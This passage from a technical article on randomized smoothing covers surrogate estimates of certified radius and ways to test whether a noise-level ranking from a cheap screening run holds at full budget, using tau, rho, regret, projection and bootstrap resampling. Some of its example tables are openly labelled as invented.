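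The result is an estimate rather than a certificate, because the Clopper–Pearson guarantee applies only to real, independent draws, and 100,000 of the draws here were never made. At sigma = 0.25 and 0.50, the predicted radius was larger than the sampled one for 19% to 23% of test images, by an average of 27% to 37%. A sampled radius from 100,000 draws is usually close to the largest that the vote can guarantee, so many of these predictions must be too large. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a stronger mathematical basis.

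An estimate can still guide a search if real draws follow. The table compares average certified radii at four noise levels.

| Method | Sigma 0.12 | Sigma 0.25 | Sigma 0.50 | Sigma 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 draws | 0.275 | 0.435 | 0.524 | 0.541 |
| 100 draws | 0.124 | 0.206 | 0.275 | 0.271 |
| Smallest surrogate | 0.244 | 0.390 | 0.494 | 0.499 |
| Largest surrogate | 0.249 | 0.383 | 0.483 | 0.484 |

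Both surrogates rank the levels correctly, though the larger one separates the top two by only 0.001. The run with 100 draws reverses that pair, but Seferis and colleagues found the correct order with the same number on similar networks. This budget is therefore too close to the limit to rely on when two levels differ by 3%.

*RRISE*, published in June 2026, adds a statistical guarantee to the surrogate. Park and colleagues first certify a separate set of calibration images with real draws and record how far the surrogate's top-class probability exceeds the sampled lower bound on each. They choose a correction, delta, large enough to cover nearly all of these excesses. If the surrogate predicts a probability q for a new image, the radius is

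R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q − delta)

The failure probability has two parts, beta for the sampling error in calibration and gamma for the share of images whose excess is larger than delta. Their sum limits the bound's average failure rate over random test images, while CERTIFY's alpha limits the failure rate for each input separately. With *RRISE*, failures could therefore be concentrated in one difficult class. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration images, which an attacker's inputs may not.

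The correction also limits the radius because q can't exceed 1. A delta of 0.01 would cap every radius at 2.33 sigma. A gamma of 0.001 requires at least 999 calibration images. With exactly 999, delta is the largest excess among them.

Park and colleagues report certified accuracy within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling on a fixed budget. On two harder image collections, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, certified accuracy was 1.23 to 1.91 times that of the earlier kind of surrogate. Another 2026 method, by Lin and colleagues, replaces noise draws on the input with calculations on the model's output probabilities. They report that it keeps a formal guarantee and cuts the computation per input almost ten-fold.

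Surrogates are a poor choice for tuning sigma because each one works for a single noise level. *RRISE* must certify about 100,000 inputs before it saves as much computation as its training used, while comparing five noise levels on 500 images requires only 2,500 certifications. In *Accelerated Smoothing*, collecting the training votes took 180 to 190 hours, whereas certifying 500 images with real draws at the paper's speed takes 1.6 hours per noise level. A surrogate that took sigma as an input could be trained once and used for many candidates. Park and colleagues mention that their framework could be extended to several noise levels, but each of their surrogates uses a fixed sigma.

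## How to test whether a ranking carries over

In the CIFAR-10 averages from Seferis and colleagues, selecting the noise level from 25 draws gives the wrong choice. This is known only because the same networks were also run with 10,000 draws. A developer who screens to save computation has no such run for comparison, but can still use several checks to estimate whether the full run would lead to the same setting. Three of these checks need no further model calls.

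### Measures of agreement

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of settings is concordant if both rankings put it in the same order and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs, and no ties,

tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Spearman's rank correlation, rho, uses positions instead of pairs. If d is the difference between a setting's positions in the two rankings and K is the number of settings, then without ties

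rho = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

Two other measures cover only the top settings. One counts how many of the best k settings in the screening run are also among the best k in the full run. The other is regret, which can also be calculated for a shortlist. *Towards NNGP-guided Neural Architecture Search* (2020), which ranks neural network designs with low-compute tests, defines "discovered performance" as the best true score among the k designs that the test ranks highest. The regret of a shortlist is the best true score overall minus the shortlist's discovered performance.

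The next table applies these measures to the four CIFAR-10 noise levels. The reference order, from 10,000 draws, is 1.00, 0.50, 0.25, 0.12 from best to worst. The last two rows are invented.

| Screening order, best first | Tau | Rho | Best two in common | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 draws: 0.50, 1.00, 0.25, 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 2 of 2 | 0.012 |
| 100 draws: 1.00, 0.50, 0.25, 0.12 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
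| Invented: 1.00, 0.25, 0.50, 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| Invented: 1.00, 0.50, 0.12, 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 2 of 2 | 0 |

With 25 draws, one of the six pairs is discordant, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The screening run ranks the wrong level first, but a shortlist of its top two levels would have no regret. The invented rankings have the same tau and rho but put the right level first, because their discordant pair doesn't include the best level.

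Ties need a different formula, and they are common when the score is certified accuracy, because every setting that can't reach the target radius scores zero. *Towards NNGP-guided Neural Architecture Search* uses

tau = (C − D) / √((C + D + T)(C + D + U))

where T and U count the ties in each ranking. Take the ImageNet networks of Cohen and colleagues at a radius of 1.5. The full-run scores are 0%, 29% and 26% at sigma = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00. With 1,000 draws the first two both score zero, which leaves one concordant pair, one discordant pair and one tie, so tau is 0.

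### How a wide grid hides disorder at the top

Suppose a developer screens ten settings, and the screening run reverses the order of the best four but ranks the other six correctly. Only 6 of the 45 pairs are discordant, so tau is 0.73 and rho is 0.88. Yet the screening run ranks the best setting fourth, and tau among the best four is −1. If the developer adds ten poor settings that both runs rank last in the same order, tau rises to 0.94 and rho to 0.98, although the screening run is no better at finding the best setting.

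*Training-free Neural Architecture Search through Variance of Knowledge of Deep Network Weights* (2025) makes the same point with two toy rankings. One swaps the two best networks with the third and fourth, and is otherwise correct. The other ranks the best networks correctly but reverses the four worst. Tau and rho are both higher for the first ranking, because it has four discordant pairs and the second has six. The paper proposes nDCG, a score borrowed from search engines, which gives more weight to the top positions.

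*Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023) calculates both correlations twice, once for all designs and once for those in the top 5% by true accuracy. That works for thousands of designs, but five noise levels are too few, so the developer can look directly at the top-ranked ones instead.

When the list of settings is short, tau can be high by chance. Four settings have only 24 possible orders, so a random order reaches a tau of at least 0.67 one time in six. Tau also counts a swap between two nearly equal noise levels as heavily as a swap between a good one and a useless one. Regret is therefore the most relevant measure for choosing a setting, though tau is more useful for learning how the score changes with the noise.

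### Six checks and their cost

Calculating the exact regret requires a full run for every setting, which would defeat the purpose of screening. The checks below need less compute. The compute estimates assume five noise levels, 500 ImageNet images, a screening run with 1,000 draws and the speed that Cohen and colleagues measured. They don't include the screening run or the one full run that follows it.

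| Check | Extra hours | Problem it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each radius ceiling with the target | 0 | A good setting that is bound to score zero |
| Project the stored counts to the full budget | 0 | A reversal caused by the small budget |
| Resample the images | 0 | A winner that depends on chance |
| Raise the screening budget to 10,000 draws | 6.9 | An order that is still changing |
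| Use the full budget on 50 images | 7.6 | Unequal shrinkage between settings |
| Full runs for the best two settings | 15.3 | The wrong order between the leaders |

The first check, described earlier, takes a minute and matters only when the score is certified accuracy at a preset radius.

### Projecting the counts

The projection that Cohen and colleagues used keeps each class's share of the votes fixed while the number of draws changes. If k of n draws gave the candidate class, the projected count for a budget of N is kN/n, and the projected bound is

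Beta⁻¹(alpha; kN/n, N − kN/n + 1)

For the earlier example input, 990 votes out of 1,000 become 99,000 out of 100,000, and the radius rises from 0.99 to 1.145. A program can do this for every stored count in seconds, calculate each setting's projected score and compare the new ranking with the old one.

The invented test set used earlier to illustrate the two biases shows what a projection can repair. With 1,000 draws, the screening run chose the wrong noise level at both target radii. Projecting its votes to 100,000 draws gives these expected scores:

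| Target radius | Score | Sigma 0.25 | Sigma 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Screening run | 50% | 33% |
| 0.50 | Projected | 50% | 54% |
| 0.50 | Full run | 50% | 55% |
| 0.75 | Screening run | 0% | 30% |
| 0.75 | Projected | 45% | 30% |
| 0.75 | Full run | 50% | 30% |

The projection picks the right level both times. But the 45% is fragile, because an image with one dissenting vote in 1,000 only just passes, and a second dissenting vote would make it fail.

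Projection is unreliable when the votes are unanimous. It scales 100 agreeing draws out of 100 up to 100,000 out of 100,000, as if p were 1, which gives the maximum radius of 3.81 sigma. If the input's true p is 0.99, a full run would give about 2.29 sigma. At that p, 37% of 100-draw runs are unanimous, and the projected radius, averaged over all possible counts, is about 20% too large.

This can lead to a wrong choice that the plain screening run would have avoided. Suppose 80 of 100 images have p = 0.99 at sigma = 0.25. Their true radius is 0.58, so a full run would certify none of them at 0.75. With 100 screening draws, about 29 of them get a unanimous vote, and the projection gives each a radius of 0.95. If a full run at sigma = 0.50 would certify 25 images at 0.75, the projection still ranks sigma = 0.25 first, and the developer who chooses it gets a certified accuracy of zero at that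 radius.

More screening draws make this error rarer. A reasonable rule is that an image that only just qualifies at the target should have about ten dissenting votes in the screening run, which requires

n ≥ 10 / (1 − Φ(r/σ))

For a target of 0.75, that is 150 draws at sigma = 0.50 and 7,400 at sigma = 0.25, each about one and a half times the smallest usable budget. A projection can therefore improve a screening run that was already large enough, but it can't be relied on to make up for one that was too small.

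Below that level, the developer can project twice, first treating unanimous votes as p = 1 and then using their lower bound from the screening run. If the same setting ranks first both times, the ranking probably doesn't depend on how the unanimous votes are treated.

Using a large run to predict what a smaller one would have produced is safer than the reverse, because 100,000 draws give a precise estimate of the vote share. The prediction still leaves out the chance variation in a small run.

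### Resampling the images

A bootstrap uses the images already certified to estimate how often another sample would have produced a different winner:

1. Pick 500 images at random from the 500 in the screening run, allowing repeats.
2. For each picked image, take its stored results at every noise level.
3. Calculate every setting's score and note the winner.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and count how often each setting wins.

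Keeping each image's results together when resampling preserves the pairing between settings. In the hypothetical ImageNet comparison, where 35 images had better results at sigma = 0.25 and 20 at sigma = 0.50, sigma = 0.25 would come out ahead in about 98% of resamples. The two leading CIFAR-10 levels are much harder to separate. At 10,000 draws, their average radii differ by 0.012, only half the standard error of one average over 500 images. Even with pairing, each level would probably come out ahead in a fair number of resamples.

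Each stored result already reflects the randomness of its noise draws, so resampling images captures error from both the choice of images and the draws. To estimate the error from the draws alone, the developer can keep the images fixed and replace each count k with a random one from a binomial distribution with n draws and probability k/n. If the winner often changes in this test, more draws per image should help. The test understates the uncertainty for unanimous votes, since a count of 100 out of 100 never changes.

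Resampling can't detect a systematic reversal, because every resample has the same bias.

### A second budget

A systematic reversal produces detectable changes in the scores as the number of draws per image increases. The developer can add 9,000 draws per image to the stored 1,000 and compare the rankings at 1,000 and 10,000 draws. Plotting each setting's score against the number of draws is best, because the gaps between settings can change well before their order does.

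The CIFAR-10 averages show why checking the order alone isn't enough. A developer who doubled the budget from 25 draws to 50 would find a tau of 1 between the two runs and might stop there with the wrong winner, even though the winner's lead had halved. A tenfold increase, from 25 draws to 250, would have revealed the reversal.

Testing a ranking at ten times the budget doesn't prove that it will hold at larger budgets, because the order can reverse more than once, as in the two-classifier example from Sun and colleagues. A narrowing gap between two noise levels is a good reason to shortlist both.

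When the score is certified accuracy, the developer should also plot it against the radius at each budget and look for curves that cross near the target.

### The full budget on a few images

Running every setting at 100,000 draws on 50 images takes a tenth of the computation of running them all on 500. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) divided its computation similarly, using 500 images from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 100,000 draws and 100 from each at a million.

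Fifty images are too few to rank the settings directly, since the standard error of a certified accuracy near 50% is then about 7 points. They are better suited to measuring how much each setting gains from the larger budget. The developer can add that gain to the screening score:

corrected score = screening score on 500 images + average gain on the 50 images

This works because the gain usually varies less between images than the radius does. Suppose that, at one noise level, the standard deviation is 0.55 for the radii and 0.15 for the gains. The corrected average radius then has a standard error of about 0.03, compared with 0.08 for an average over the 50 images alone. If the corrected scores change the order of the settings, the small budget affected some settings more than others.

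The 50 images should be a random subset of the 500. Choosing images with unanimous votes because they look interesting would overstate the gain.

### Full runs for a shortlist

The last check is a full run of each of the best k settings on all the images. This corrects any reversals in their ranking but can't recover a winner that missed the shortlist. *Multi-fidelity Neural Architecture Search with Knowledge Distillation* (2020) argues for combining quick and full tests because the two typically have different winners, even when their results correlate strongly.

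The earlier checks should determine the size of the shortlist. It should include the screening winner, any setting that wins a noticeable share of the resamples or overtakes the winner in a projection, and any setting that the screening budget could not test at the target radius. If four of the five settings qualify, screening has saved little, and the developer may as well run all five.

With two full runs, the developer again has to halve alpha for both or choose between them on separate validation images.

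### Evidence from other fields

Researchers who tune training settings or search for network designs have compared cheap and expensive rankings for years. Their results vary widely:

- *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, using the same five random configurations on school mathematics problems. Rho was 0.90 and tau 0.80.
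- *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (2023) trained models on a tenth of the data and on all of it. The median rho was above 0.85 in most cases. The similarity between the two sets of top-10% configurations was lower, with medians above 60%.
- *Start Small, Think Big* (2022) ran 30 configurations of a model for knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. Fewer training passes and a smaller graph both preserved the ranking well, and a combination of the two did better still on low budgets. Even for the best method, agreement improved as the budget grew.
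- *Frozen Layers* (2025) saved memory by training only some layers of a small language model. With enough training data, the ranking of configurations stayed very close to the one from full training even when few layers were trainable.
- *SGAS* (2019) examined DARTS, a popular method that searches for network designs with a lightweight model and then trains the chosen design from scratch. Tau between the two phases was 0.16 for one version and −0.29 for the other.

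The language-model study compared five configurations, so its strong-looking figures correspond to exactly one swap between neighbours in the ranking. If that swap involved the top two, tuning on the small model would have led to the wrong configuration. The study also found a systematic failure with learning rates above 0.000005, which could do well on the small model but make the large one overfit.

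*PriorBand* (2023) ranked 25 configurations on each of its test problems and called a problem highly correlated if rho reached 0.8 at 10% of the full budget. The paper notes that successive halving needs strong correlation to work well. The threshold is a convention for sorting test problems, and the ranking at 25 CIFAR-10 draws would meet it even though its top noise level is the wrong one.

These results apply only loosely to noise settings. In most of these experiments, the smaller run trains a different model from the larger one, on less data or for less time, and nobody can calculate in advance how its score will differ. A screening run queries the same network as the full run, so each image has the same p in both. Only the number of votes changes, and the effect of that can be calculated exactly with the Clopper–Pearson formula. Rankings by average certified radius should therefore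 carry over better than most rankings in those fields, and the CIFAR-10 results at 100 draws and above are consistent with this.

Certified accuracy is less comparable between small and full runs than the accuracy used in hyperparameter tuning. A network trained for a tenth of the usual time is worse than the finished one, but a good configuration rarely scores exactly zero. In a certification run whose radius ceiling is below the target radius, even a good configuration always scores zero. High correlations between short and full runs in hyperparameter tuning are therefore no reason to skip the ceiling check.

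### Evidence for noise settings

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a study of how well rankings of noise parameters agree between certification budgets. The tau and regret figures in this section were calculated from averages that Seferis and colleagues published for a different purpose.

*Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Nandy, Saha and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest match to the two-stage procedure, a method called Auto-Noise that picks sigma separately for each image. It certifies the image at eight noise levels from 0.12 to 1.0 with 1,000 draws each, keeps the level with the largest radius, and recertifies at that level with 100,000 draws. The search adds 8,000 draws, or 8% of the final run.

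Nandy and colleagues state that a small sample underestimates the radii but still allows a fair comparison of noise levels. They also concede that 1,000 draws may not identify the best level reliably. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with noise at sigma = 0.5, Auto-Noise raised the average certified radius from 0.494 to 0.821, so choosing among eight levels beats one fixed level, at least by this score. The result doesn't show how often the small sample chose the same level as the full budget would have, because checking this would have required full runs at all eight levels. The radii also have the weakness of any method that picks sigma from the input.

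The formulas suggest that comparing noise levels with few draws can favour the wrong one. Suppose an image has p = 0.99999 at sigma = 0.75 and p = 0.995 at sigma = 1.00. With 1,000 draws and typical votes, the radii are 1.85 and 2.13, so Auto-Noise would choose sigma = 1.00. With 100,000 draws, the radii would be 2.80 and 2.53, so that choice would make the radius about 10% smaller.

The grid search in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* provides more indirect evidence, because its final certified accuracy improved as the draws per level rose from one to ten. However, even ten draws is far below any sensible screening budget, and the paper compares final scores rather than rankings.

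A group that already runs full certifications could test directly whether a ranking carries over, with little extra computation. It would need vote counts at 100,000 draws for perhaps ten noise levels, several training methods and a few datasets. Random subsets of the votes would stand in for smaller runs, so one set of draws could provide tau and regret at every budget. The group could take these subsets from individually recorded votes or simulate them from the total counts.

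### What a paper should report

Readers can judge the tuning only if a paper describes the rejected settings as well as the chosen one. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) is a good model in several respects. It gives alpha and the number of draws (10,000, plus 100 to guess the class), explains that it used a tenth of the usual number to save computation, and notes that more draws would improve its results. It also states that its results are the best over all the hyperparameters tried, and it releases its training and certification logs.

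Li reports the number of inputs as well as the number of draws. The test uses 40 samples from each class of network traffic, and Li gives 95% confidence intervals where they affect the interpretation. With 160 samples, the interval around a score of 50% extends nearly 8 points either way. On another dataset, one class has only 8 samples. Li averages the score over five classes, so each of those 8 samples changes it by 2.5 points.

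For a two-stage search, a complete account could fit in a small table. The entries here are invented:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidates | Sigma = 0.25, 0.37, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00 with one pretrained denoiser and classifier |
| Selection rule | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5, fixed before screening |
| Screening run | 1,000 draws plus 100 for the class guess, alpha 0.001, 500 validation images |
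| Screening scores | All five, with the paired standard error of each gap to the leader |
| Checks | Same winner at 10,000 draws and in 91% of resamples |
| Full run | 100,000 new draws for the best two, alpha 0.0005 each, 500 test images |
| Full-run scores | Both settings, at every radius |

A paper that reports tau should also give the number of settings, the regret and the budget used as the reference. It should keep evidence about the ranking separate from the final result, because readers could otherwise take a good final score as proof that the low-compute ranking was right, when any of the leading candidates might have scored just as well. For example, *Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026), which searches for small networks with a low-compute evaluator, reports tau, rho and the overlap of the top five alongside the quality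 of the designs it finds.

The most useful addition is the file of stored vote counts described earlier, which lets readers repeat the projection and resampling for the radius they need.
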